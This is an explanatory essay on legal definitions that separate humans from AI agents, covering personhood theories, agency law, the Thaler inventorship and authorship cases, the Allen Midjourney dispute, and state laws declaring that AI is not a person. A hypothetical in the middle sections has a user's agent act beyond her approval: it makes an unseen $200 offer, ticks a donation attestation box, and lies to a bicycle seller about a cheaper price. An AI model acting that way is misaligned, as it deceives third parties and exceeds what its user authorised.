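# Legal definitions that separate human persons from AI agents

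## What the law means by a person, and what an AI agent is

Many laws depend on who or what did something. Only humans can vote or marry, but both humans and companies can sign a lease, own land or sue. Legislators mark the difference mainly with the words "person," "natural person" and "individual," which for most of their history served only to distinguish humans from companies. Since the late 1990s legislators have added words for software, including "bot" and "electronic agent," a term from US contract statutes. Both sets of terms are hard to apply to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's instructions. When an agent buys a ticket for the human who asked for it, a human and a machine both contribute to the same act, so a definition that separates humans from machines may not fit.

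### Natural persons, legal persons and individuals

A natural person is a human being. A legal person is any human or entity that the law allows to hold rights and duties, including companies, cities and states. Some lawyers use "legal person" only for nonhumans. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), for example, gives "legal," "artificial" and "juristic" as labels for a corporation or a municipality, and "natural" for a human. The broad sense is safer because "natural person" is then the only term that distinguishes humans from other legal persons.

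"Artificial person" is an old name for a corporation and has nothing to do with artificial intelligence. The idea behind it goes back to Roman law, as Kurki points out in *Legal Personhood* (2023). The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Rhode Island Corporate Power Reset Act* (2026), a bill to keep corporate money out of elections, still uses the term and defines it as an entity that gets its existence, legal status or limited liability from state law. A program gets none of these from the state, so an AI agent is not an artificial person in this sense.

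The Dictionary Act, 1 U.S.C. § 1 (2016), sets the default meaning of "person" in federal statutes. Unless a statute's context indicates otherwise, "person" and "whoever" include individuals and organizations such as corporations, partnerships and joint stock companies. A federal law that forbids "any person" to do something therefore normally binds companies too, and a drafter who means only humans has to write "natural person" or "individual." The Act lists individuals separately from companies, which reflects the usual meaning of "individual," a single human being.

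Software is not on the list. Congress wrote "include" rather than "mean," which leaves the list open on its face, but everything on it is a body that human beings have organized for some purpose, and a program is a poor fit. The definition of "individual" is also open-ended. Under 1 U.S.C. § 8, which Congress added in 2002, "person," "human being," "child" and "individual" include every infant of the species homo sapiens born alive. Because the verb is again "include," the section guarantees that a newborn counts without ruling out anything else, and Congress left the courts to decide whether anything else could count.

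### Two theories of what makes a legal person

On what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties. Liebman traces the standard wording to the legal scholar John Chipman Gray, who in 1909 defined a person as "a subject of legal rights and duties" and added that either alone was enough. The definition does not depend on biology. The philosopher Richard Tur described personhood as an "empty slot," and corporations, ships and, in some legal systems, gods and animals have filled it. On this view, the only reason software is not a person today is that no legislature or court has given it rights or duties of its own, and one new statute could change that. No court had yet granted AI personhood when Kalantry (2025) wrote *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Some judges require both rights and duties, as a New York court did in 2014 when it refused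 to treat a chimpanzee as a person. Kurki objects that infants would also fail this test.

Kurki thinks the simple formula fails in ordinary cases. If rights protect their holders' choices, then infants have no rights, because they cannot make legal choices, yet the law counts them as persons. If rights protect their holders' interests, then animals have rights under cruelty laws, yet courts keep refusing to call them persons. His Bundle Theory treats personhood more like ownership, as a cluster of separate legal positions that he calls incidents. The passive incidents, which require no ability to act, are protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being property, and standing to sue through a representative. The active incidents are the power to make contracts and similar decisions for oneself, and liability for crimes and civil wrongs. An infant has the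 passive incidents, and an adult of sound mind normally has both kinds. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood, so it can be partial. Courts in the antebellum United States, for example, treated enslaved people as property but also convicted them as criminals.

The drawback of the bundle theory is its complexity. In *Shaving Ockham* (2021), Fasel argues that a one-line definition, on which a legal person is whoever holds fundamental rights, accounts for the same beliefs about infants, animals, enslaved people and companies. That may well be right for animals, his main subject. For software, the bundle theory has a practical advantage because it makes piecemeal treatment easy to describe. A legislature could let a program conclude contracts, and do nothing else, without having to declare it a person. Neither theory helps much in deciding who bought a ticket when a program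 clicked the button.

### What an AI agent does

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, defines AI agents by their capacity to plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. For example, an agent can book a trip, whereas a chatbot suggests an itinerary and leaves the booking to the user. In outline, the user types a goal in ordinary language and a language model turns it into steps. Software around the model carries out one step, such as opening a page, and returns the result to the model as text or a screenshot. The model then produces the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the software stops to ask the user a question.

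Two common ways for an agent to reach an online shop are through an API and through the ordinary website. An API is a channel that a business opens for other people's programs, and the business decides what those programs can do there. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, rely heavily on that control. On ordinary websites, an agent can work much as a human does. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser. If the user has logged in, the site receives requests from her account, with her name, delivery address and saved card. The site's records show a visit by a customer unless the agent identifies itself, or its speed or some technical trace reveals it.

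### Why agency law does not count software as an agent

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before programmers did, and in law an agent is a person who acts for another person. The standard American definition is in § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that judges often follow although it does not bind them. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. A program is not a person, and it probably cannot consent to anything. According to comment e to § 1.04, which Kolt quotes, a program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent," and programs are, "at present," "instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

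This distinction has practical consequences because agency law depends on what the agent believes and what the agent owes. Actual authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office some 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when the post office would have charged $75. She likely had authority, since a reasonable assistant would have thought the urgency justified the expense, and in that case the boss must reimburse her. If the assistant were a program, it is hard to know what would count as its reasonable belief. An agent who betrays the principal can lose the job and be sued, and one who conceals that there is a principal becomes a party to the contract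 and is responsible for performing it. These sanctions do not carry over to a program, because it has no money and nobody can sue it.

If a program is an instrument, roughly like a fax machine, its output is attributed to its user. This rule is simple and favors the other party to the deal. It is harder to accept when the program does something the user did not ask for and could not have foreseen, because the principal of a human agent could at least argue that the agent had no authority.

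Kolt calls the *Restatement*'s position the apparent consensus but finds weaknesses in it. The words "at present" leave room for change, and the drafters cited a single article in support but did not cite earlier opposing work. Matthew Scherer, one of the dissenters Kolt cites, has argued that agency law already accounts for agents who use discretion and sometimes defy instructions, so it would suit autonomous software. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, raises an objection that seems stronger. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law could release the user from liability precisely when she had lost control of the software, and leave the injured party with a claim against a program. Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to design against, without applying it directly to software.

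Writing about AI still uses "agent" for the software and "principal" for the human or company it works for. In this usage, neither word implies that the law of agency applies.

### Four questions about one morning's errands

Ana, a hypothetical user, has an AI agent on her laptop. It is logged in to her email, ticket and marketplace accounts, and her bank card is saved in the browser. She asks it to buy two concert tickets, answer messages from the seller of a used bicycle she wants, file a public-records request with the city, and donate $50 to a candidate's campaign. The agent shows her the seats and the price, and she approves the purchase. She also approves the donation. She never sees the messages the agent sends to the seller under her name, or the final wording of the records request. The agent also ticks a box on the donation page confirming that the money is the donor's own, and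 Ana never sees that box.

A legislature might write a definition to settle any of four questions about that morning, and wording that works for one may be useless for another. One is whether a human, a company or a program is acting. The terms "natural person" and "individual" address that question, as do the clauses in which Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a person. In Ana's case, everyone can agree that her agent is software and still disagree about who wrote to the bicycle seller.

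Deciding whose act it was requires an attribution rule, a legal rule that assigns a machine's output to someone. Defendants have tried to avoid attribution by arguing about what kind of thing the machine is. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline refused the discount, and the customer took the dispute to a Canadian tribunal. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline suggested the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." The tribunal rejected the argument. According to Kalantry, a California statute also prevents defendants in civil cases from pleading that an AI acted autonomously. Ana's tickets are fairly simple to attribute, since she approved them. But if the agent promised the bicycle seller $200 in a message she never read, someone has to decide whether Ana made that promise.

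Whether the other party knows about the go-between is a separate matter. The bicycle seller knows he is dealing with Ana, but he thinks she is writing to him herself. Disclosure laws deal with this, some of them through a perception test, which depends on whether a reasonable person would take the machine for a human. Agency law also has rules about concealment, but they cover the reverse situation, in which a third party deals with a visible go-between without knowing whom the go-between represents.

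A rule can be clear about status, attribution and disclosure and still fail because nobody can prove whether a person or an agent acted. The ticket company, the city and the campaign each have a record of what Ana submitted, but the record may look much the same whether she or her agent typed it. One proposed remedy is a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without necessarily revealing who. It would show the city that there is a person behind the records request, but if Ana lets her agent carry the credential, it would not show that she had read the request.

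## Inventors and authors: the word "individual" in court

In 2019 the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to obtain a copyright and two patents for work that he said machines had done alone. He named a program called the Creativity Machine as the only author of a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise." He named DABUS, a system he described to the Patent Office as a type of "Creativity Machine," as the only inventor of a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container." Thaler claimed the rights for himself.

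No existing statute explicitly barred a machine from being an author or an inventor, so the applications tested whether the statutes' ordinary words already excluded machines. The tests were unusually clean because Thaler insisted that he had contributed nothing to the conception of the inventions, and he wrote on the copyright form that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Patent Office did not dispute his account, so the courts assumed it was true without deciding whether DABUS had really invented anything.

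### An inventor is an "individual"

A US patent application has to name the inventor. Thaler named his AI system, DABUS, submitted the inventor's sworn statement on its behalf, and attached a document that purported to assign its rights to him. The Patent Office treated the applications as incomplete because they lacked a valid inventor, and a district court agreed. The Federal Circuit affirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), relying largely on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor. Since 2011, § 100(f) has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, or "the individuals collectively" if there were several.

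The Act does not define "individual," so the judges relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012). The relatives of Azzam Rahim, an American who died in the custody of Palestinian intelligence officers in 1995, had sued the Palestinian Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization under a statute that allows suits against "an individual" who commits torture. The Court held that an organization is not an individual. It noted that in everyday speech "the individual left the room" can only refer to a human, and that the Dictionary Act lists individuals separately from organizations. But this is only the default meaning. Congress can give the word a broader one, and the Court itself had read it more broadly in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) because the usual meaning would have produced an absurd result.

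Part of the reasoning in *Mohamad* does not apply to software. Rahim's relatives had cited dictionaries in which an "individual" can be any single being or thing. The Court replied that a foreign state, which everyone agreed the statute did not cover, is just as much a single thing as the Palestine Liberation Organization. That is a good answer about organizations, but it does not exclude a computer program. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, doubted that the word alone could decide even Rahim's case. He relied on the drafting history, in which a sponsor had replaced "person" with "individual" to keep corporations out and nobody was thinking about machines.

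The Federal Circuit also checked the default meaning of "individual" against the rest of the Patent Act. The Act refers to an individual as "himself or herself," never "itself." It also requires inventors to declare that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. The judges did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but they saw no evidence in the record that one can, and they noted that Thaler had made the declaration himself.

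Thaler's main textual argument relied on § 101, which allows "whoever" invents something useful to obtain a patent. "Whoever" is broader than "individual," but the court answered that § 101 makes every patent subject to the Act's other requirements, including the definition of an inventor. Thaler also argued that patents on inventions made by machines would encourage innovation. The court called this speculative and said it was no reason to depart from clear text. South Africa had already granted patents with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office was not interpreting the American statute.

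### "Author" has no definition

The Copyright Act does not define "author," and the D.C. Circuit needed a much longer argument to reach the same result in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The judges considered whether each of the Act's provisions on authors made sense for a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. After the author's death, certain rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. A transfer of copyright requires the owner's signature. Unpublished works are protected regardless of the author's nationality or domicile, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. An author also owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, which requires the author to be able to own property. The Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them.

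Each of these clues is weak by itself, and the court admitted that none was a necessary condition of authorship. Many authors have no children, for example, and married American women in the nineteenth century could be authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights. The court claimed that the Act as a whole fits humans and not machines. It added that the Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act, and that the court could presume Congress had accepted this settled meaning.

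The work-made-for-hire rule complicates this reading because it treats an employer, which can be a corporation, as the author of what its employees create. The court pointed to the statute's wording, which says the employer "is considered the author." It read this to mean that a human creates the work and the law immediately transfers that human's authorship to the employer. Thaler had argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, but without a human creator there was no authorship to transfer.

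Defining the word looks like the safer choice for a drafter. If a legislature let programs own property and sign documents, as Kurki's bundle theory would permit, two of the D.C. Circuit's clues would no longer support its reading, but "individual" in the Patent Act would still mean a human being. Australia, whose patent statute leaves "inventor" undefined, offers some evidence for this. AI Law Wiki's *Thaler v Vidal* records that the Federal Court there at first accepted DABUS as an inventor, before the Full Court reversed the decision.

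The UK Patents Act 1977 does define the inventor, but more loosely, as the "actual deviser" of the invention. The definition does not specify that the deviser must be human. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously against Thaler in December 2023, reasoning that the Act requires an applicant to identify the person who devised the invention and that DABUS is not a person. The court also rejected his fallback argument that the owner of a machine owns its inventions, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The judges saw no basis for extending that principle from physical things to ideas.

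The US Supreme Court has declined to hear either of Thaler's American cases. It turned down the patent case in April 2023 and the copyright case, without comment, on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Neither refusal is a ruling on the merits. The refusal in the copyright case leaves the D.C. Circuit's decision standing and the Supreme Court's own view unknown (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case*, 2026).

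### How much the human has to contribute

Most people who use AI contribute at least a request, but Thaler disclaimed any creative role, so neither American court had to decide how much of the work must be human. The Federal Circuit noted that its case did not involve inventions made by humans with AI assistance, and the D.C. Circuit set aside disagreements about how much AI involvement is too much.

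The US Patent Office has answered this question twice, in different ways. Its guidance of February 2024 borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about human co-inventors. The test requires each inventor to contribute significantly to the invention and do more than explain what is already well known. The Office applied it to a single human working with an AI system, and required that person to have contributed significantly to every claim in the patent. Merely owning the system or giving it a problem was not enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be.

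In November 2025 the Office withdrew that guidance entirely. It now reasons that the *Pannu* test assesses the contributions of several people, and an AI system is not a person, so someone who uses one without human collaborators has no co-inventor. The new guidance treats AI as equipment, comparable to a laboratory instrument or a research database. Inventorship then depends on the traditional test of conception, which is whether the human formed in her own mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

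The new guidance could turn out to be stricter for people who use AI, although it sounds friendlier to them. Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the agent searches the literature, runs simulations and returns one candidate with instructions for making it. Under the 2024 test, a carefully designed prompt might have been a significant enough contribution. The 2025 test requires the complete idea to have formed in the chemist's mind, and it is unclear whether reading the agent's answer would count. Neither document binds the courts.

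The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control over the output to be its authors. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt supplies the idea and the system determines most of the expression. Users can still claim copyright in what they add themselves, for example by editing the output.

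Jason Allen is challenging this position in a federal court in Colorado. He used Midjourney, an image generator, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art prize at a state fair. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes his process. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time. He chose among them, asked for variations and eventually accepted one picture, which he retouched in Photoshop and enlarged. The Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. When he declined, the Office refused the whole application.

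The Office compares Allen to a client who commissions a work. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman who told programmers what her company needed but took no part in the coding was not an author of the program. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man who had a printer assemble a map from his detailed instructions could be its author, because the printer had only transcribed his expression.

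Allen's case therefore depends largely on whether Midjourney is more like the programmers or the printer. The Office argues that Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions, and that much of each image comes from its training data and the random noise it starts from. It also sees Allen's hundreds of attempts as a sign that he could not control the result. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares his use of AI to the use of a camera. The comparison has some merit, since a photographer may also take hundreds of pictures and keep one. But a photographer who chooses the viewpoint and the moment largely determines what the camera records, whereas a single Midjourney prompt produces four different pictures.

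The Office's argument is hard to reconcile with some of the history behind the human-author rule. To show that computers could not be authors, the D.C. Circuit quoted a 1978 report by a commission Congress had set up, which called the computer "an inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. If that were true of Midjourney, Allen would have a strong claim to everything it produced for him, so the Office can deny him copyright in the image only because the description no longer fits.

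In August 2025, Allen asked the court to rule in his favor without a trial. The Office filed its own request in January 2026, which was still the latest development Law360 listed as of June 2026.

A human illustrator who works on commission is the author of the drawing and can transfer the copyright to the client. If an AI agent makes the drawing, there is no author, and in the Office's view nobody holds a copyright in the part the agent made. A person can therefore be responsible for an agent's words without owning them. For example, a court might hold Ana to the $200 her agent offered for the bicycle and still find that she was not the author of the message.

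### Leaving the machine off the form

An applicant might avoid all this by naming a human and not mentioning the machine. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect for roughly this reason. The D.C. Circuit's opinion gives the prediction some support by saying that the author can be the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI. Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the Creativity Machine, but the court refused to consider this argument, which he had not raised before the Copyright Office. The UK Supreme Court remarked that his patent case might well have gone differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a sophisticated tool.

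The tactic has limits because the Office can examine how a work was made, regardless of who the application names as its author. Allen's application named him as the only author and did not mention AI, but the Office learned about Midjourney from the national press and asked him how he had made the picture. Kristina Kashtanova applied in September 2022 to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with Midjourney images. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* notes that the Office first registered the whole book. In February 2023, after considering how the book was made, the Office decided that the registration could not cover the images.

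The Office could do so only because it found out. It examines about half a million applications a year and relies mainly on what applicants tell it. A less famous artist who did not disclose this would probably have received a certificate for the entire picture.

That certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, but a defendant accused of copying can challenge it. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a 2023 decision in which a New Mexico court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work. For patent applicants, a willfully false inventor's declaration is also a crime. These sanctions deter people mainly when the work is valuable enough to fight over. They also require proof of what the machine did, and the user holds much of that evidence. Allen refused to show the Office his prompts and gave only a general description of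 them.

Despite Thaler's defeats, applicants who disclose their use of AI can still register the parts of a work they made themselves. The Office reports that it has granted thousands of registrations for works made with AI, and it says that Allen could probably have had one too if he had disclaimed the Midjourney image. Because disclosure means giving up the machine's part, the temptation to stay silent is strongest for someone whose AI agent did nearly everything.

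## State laws declaring that AI is not a person

Thaler lost because judges concluded that Congress's wording, chosen without machines in mind, did not cover them. Some state legislatures have instead enacted exclusion clauses, which state that AI is not a "person" for the purposes of a law. Idaho enacted the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022, including those four.

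The early laws had little to do with AI. Idaho's governor signed the first one in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. According to Liebman's account of the hearings, legislators worried mostly about rights for trees, rivers and farm animals. The Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her. Her example involving machines was a proposed brothel in Texas, where she said robots had been about to receive workers' rights. The debate in Utah was largely about the Great Salt Lake, which some residents wanted to protect by making it a legal person. Most sponsors have focused on AI itself only since 2025.

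### The four enacted laws

Idaho Code § 5-346 provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. The same rule covers nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements." The section does not define AI or personhood, or specify who is barred from granting it. The legislature placed it among the rules on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, so an obvious use would be to stop a program from suing in its own name, although the wording is not limited to lawsuits.

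Nichols's first draft excluded too much from personhood. It covered "animals," which includes human beings, and "inanimate objects," which arguably includes corporations. Within a week she added the word "nonhuman" and a second sentence, which preserves the status of any company or other entity that Idaho law recognized as a legal person "prior to July 1, 2022." On a strict reading, the second sentence protects only companies that existed before that date, so a company formed in 2023 would have to argue that it is not an inanimate object. A more sensible reading is that it protects the kinds of entity Idaho recognized in 2022, such as corporations and limited liability companies.

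Under Utah Code § 63G-32-102, a governmental entity may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" anything on a list that includes AI, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The ban on recognizing personhood closes a loophole, because a judge could otherwise claim to be recognizing a status that a program already had. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, said it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it," but this misdescribes the law, since companies are still persons in Utah.

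North Dakota's original text was the most drastic. House Bill 1361 would have prohibited granting personhood, "or any right personhood entails," to AI, animals, corporations and governmental entities. Taken literally, that would have left companies in the state unable to own property or sue. The legislature removed the prohibition and enacted a definition of "person" that excludes AI and applies wherever the word appears in the state's code.

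Liebman does not class North Dakota's definition of "person" with the Idaho and Utah laws, while AI Frontiers counts it as a ban on AI personhood. Liebman's reading seems better. If a North Dakota statute allows "any person" to inspect a register, a program has no such right under the definition. But the definition does not forbid a court to recognize a right for the program that does not depend on that word, and a later statute could define "person" differently.

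Tennessee took the same approach after narrowing its bill. As filed, the bill also defined "life," "natural person" and "human being," the last of which included the unborn from fertilization onward. According to Legilist's *SB 837*, a Senate amendment of April 6, 2026 removed all three definitions and left only a rule that a "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or "any type of machine." The House passed the bill 93 to 2 and the Senate passed it 26 to 6, and it became Public Chapter 781 on April 28 (FastDemocracy's *HB 849*). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among the bills that Governor Bill Lee signed.

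Tennessee's long list is useful because a law that excludes only "artificial intelligence" invites argument about whether a simple script counts as AI. Tennessee avoids that argument by also excluding software programs, which include scripts whether or not they are intelligent.

### The longer bills in Ohio and Missouri

Ohio's House Bill 469 and Missouri's Senate Bill 859 are nearly identical and much more detailed than the enacted laws. Both even define "emergent properties" but never use the term. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarizes a survey of all these bills, reports ample evidence that sponsors in different states coordinated.

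The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines a "person" as a human being or any entity that has "legal personhood" under Ohio law, and it explicitly excludes AI systems. Because the definition relies on other Ohio laws to determine which entities have legal personhood, the exclusion has no effect unless one of those laws treats AI as a person. Even then, it would apply only to the chapter in which the definition appears.

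That chapter hardly uses the word "person." The definition could matter mainly in a rule that assigns everything an AI system generates to the "person" responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, where the exclusion prevents one AI system from owning another's output. A separate section applies more broadly and forbids anyone to grant an AI system "any form of legal personhood."

The rest of the bill declares AI nonsentient, voids any marriage to it, and bars it from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Unlike the four enacted laws, the bill also makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm that an AI system causes.

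This rule is unclear because an "owner" is anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system. Ana deploys her agent, but a company created it and probably still controls parts of it, so both could be owners. The bill protects developers from liability for a user's misuse unless there was negligence or a design defect, but it doesn't specify whether this protection applies to a developer who is also an owner. A court would have to decide how to divide liability between Ana and the company.

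The remaining bills had not become law by September 1, 2026, when AI Frontiers published its count, and most of the legislatures considering them had finished their regular sessions. Oklahoma's bill came close, passing the House 94 to 2 in March. Wisconsin's AB 959, which would also have declared that AI is not conscious, failed. Ohio's legislature can still act on House Bill 469 until its two-year session ends in December 2026. In Kentucky, Democratic Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

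### A company run by AI

The enacted laws leave a gap because they allow companies to be persons. A program cannot be a person, but it can make decisions for a company, which then owns the property, signs the contracts and brings the lawsuits.

A limited liability company (LLC) is the easiest vehicle for this. American statutes give an LLC's organizers great freedom over what to put in its operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook. As a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) explains, the agreement can give direct legal effect to the output of any software, provided someone can prove that output to a court. A human could form an LLC, adopt an agreement that requires it to follow a certain program's output, and transfer money to the company. Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that LLC statutes can already give software "the basic capabilities of legal personhood"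 in this way, such as making contracts and owning property.

In Bayern's most striking version, the human then resigns and leaves the company with no members. This step is the weakest point of the plan because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days, and whether an operating agreement can override that rule is open to dispute. But the step is not really necessary. If the human remains the only member and never overrules the program, AI runs the company for all practical purposes, and nobody disputes that the company is valid.

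Idaho's law does not appear to stop any of this. The state grants personhood to the LLC, which the second sentence of § 5-346 protects, not to the program. In Utah, an official who registers the company recognizes the company as a person, not the software. Tennessee's definition might do slightly more. If its company law allows only a "person" to be a manager, a program cannot hold that title, but a human manager can still promise to follow the program's instructions.

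In an article that Liebman cites, Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies operated through AI. "Conflict" may be too strong, since the two can coexist, but this means that AI could still exercise a legal person's powers through a company despite the ban. A judge could decide that a company with no humans in it is really just a program and therefore falls under the ban. That would be a bold ruling, because the law normally treats a company as separate from whoever controls it.

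The gap also affects liability. Suppose the AI-run LLC has $1,000 in the bank and causes $100,000 in damage. The injured party can sue but will normally collect no more than the company has, because limited liability protects the people behind it. Many sponsors of exclusion clauses fear that AI personhood would give businesses this kind of protection, which an ordinary LLC already provides.

AI Frontiers notes that the exclusion laws do not address companies run by nonpersons and suggests that such companies could provide early evidence on how AI responds to legal incentives. The enacted laws do have this gap, but the Ohio and Missouri bills would void any appointment of AI as an officer, director, manager "or similar role". If a supplier signed a contract with a company whose only manager was an AI, and that appointment was void from the start, it is unclear whether anyone had authority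 to bind the company. The supplier might be worse off than without the bill.

Both bills also address piercing the corporate veil, the doctrine under which a court makes a company's owners pay its debts. They list almost the same three grounds: underfunding an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages, using a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, and directly controlling the AI's risks while using layers of companies as a shield. Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859* lets courts pierce the veil on any of these grounds when an AI system causes significant harm. Under Ohio's bill, parent companies and key stakeholders are not liable through veil piercing unless the injured party proves one of the grounds. This wording might prevent plaintiffs from relying on other valid grounds in cases under the new chapter.

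### When the agent acts for a human

Ana's agent was not a person before any of these laws, and she was not relying on it to be one. In Idaho or Utah, it could still buy the tickets with her card and write to the bicycle seller in her name. The exclusion means that the software did not make the $200 promise as a party in its own right, but it does not establish that Ana made the promise.

The clauses do rule out one defense. In Tennessee, Air Canada could not argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, at least under any statute that uses the word "person." But the Canadian tribunal rejected that argument without an exclusion clause, and other courts would probably have done the same.

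Cases are harder when a law punishes a "person" who acts with a certain state of mind. Suppose the agent falsely told the seller that Ana had found the same bicycle elsewhere for $150, and he lowered his price. Fraud normally requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Ana did not know about the message, and the software cannot commit fraud because it is not a person. An exclusion clause confirms that the software is not a person but does not address Ana's lack of knowledge, so the seller has lost money and there may be no wrongdoer. Ohio's bill would make the owner or user responsible for the harm, but its next section refers to negligence, so it is debatable whether Ana would have to pay if she had not been careless.

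According to *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026), the Kentucky proposal aims to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used AI to carry out a crime. That is easy to accept for someone who told the agent to lie, but it would not obviously help with Ana, who gave no such instruction.

### The argument over accountability

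Supporters mostly want to keep humans and companies responsible for what their machines do. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said he wanted to act early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI." Sital Kalantry, a law professor, said that if a self-driving car were a person, someone it injured might be unable to hold the manufacturer liable. Michael Froomkin, another law professor, shared the worry but thought other problems were more urgent. He said it is unclear in some states whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which have very different liability rules.

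*Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) makes a broader case for excluding AI. Ehrett expects AI personhood to protect AI companies from lawsuits, increase their political power, and make relationships between humans and chatbots more respectable. He points out that the question has already come up indirectly. When parents sued the chatbot company Character.AI over their teenager's suicide, the company replied that the First Amendment protects speech, "not just human speakers." Ehrett would prefer courts to treat AI as a tool and apply ordinary product liability. Other supporters have religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, has said that only humans are made in the image of God.

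Critics reply that a ban does not make any company more accountable. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that existing law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, and that a ban could discourage later legislators from working out who should pay when highly autonomous systems cause damage. AI Frontiers adds that finding any human at fault in such cases may become difficult. If an AI agent owned assets, a court could take them, and the threat of losing them might influence how the agent behaved. That benefit is speculative, and a legislature could pursue part of it without personhood, for instance by making the agent's user or developer liable without proof of fault (strict liability). AI Frontiers accepts that strict liability may be enough for today's language models.

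Tony Rost's main objection in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* is that the laws include no process for revising them. None will expire if the legislature doesn't renew it, and none requires a review if the science changes. He proposes a ten-year limit, or a mandatory review whenever a body such as the National Academies finds that the scientific understanding of AI minds has materially changed. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

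This objection is weaker when applied to the laws now in force, for two reasons. First, a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute at any time, so the exclusion need not be "permanent". Second, the four enacted clauses concern legal status, not consciousness, and corporations show that a legislature can settle legal status without taking a position on consciousness. Most declarations that AI is not conscious are in bills that have not passed. A California law of September 2026 includes one, but only in its introductory findings, not its operative rules. Rost's point about permanence is stronger in practice, since legislators rarely revisit a law that causes no visible trouble.

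Courts might also strike down these laws. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending when Rost wrote.

### California's narrower exclusion

California took a different approach in Senate Bill 1159, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The legislature asserted in the bill's findings that AI systems lack consciousness and other "essential attributes of personhood," but the operative provisions cover only dealings with government. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the bill excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in seven laws on public participation, including those on public records, open meetings and environmental review. No legislator voted against it on the floor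 of either house. It has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

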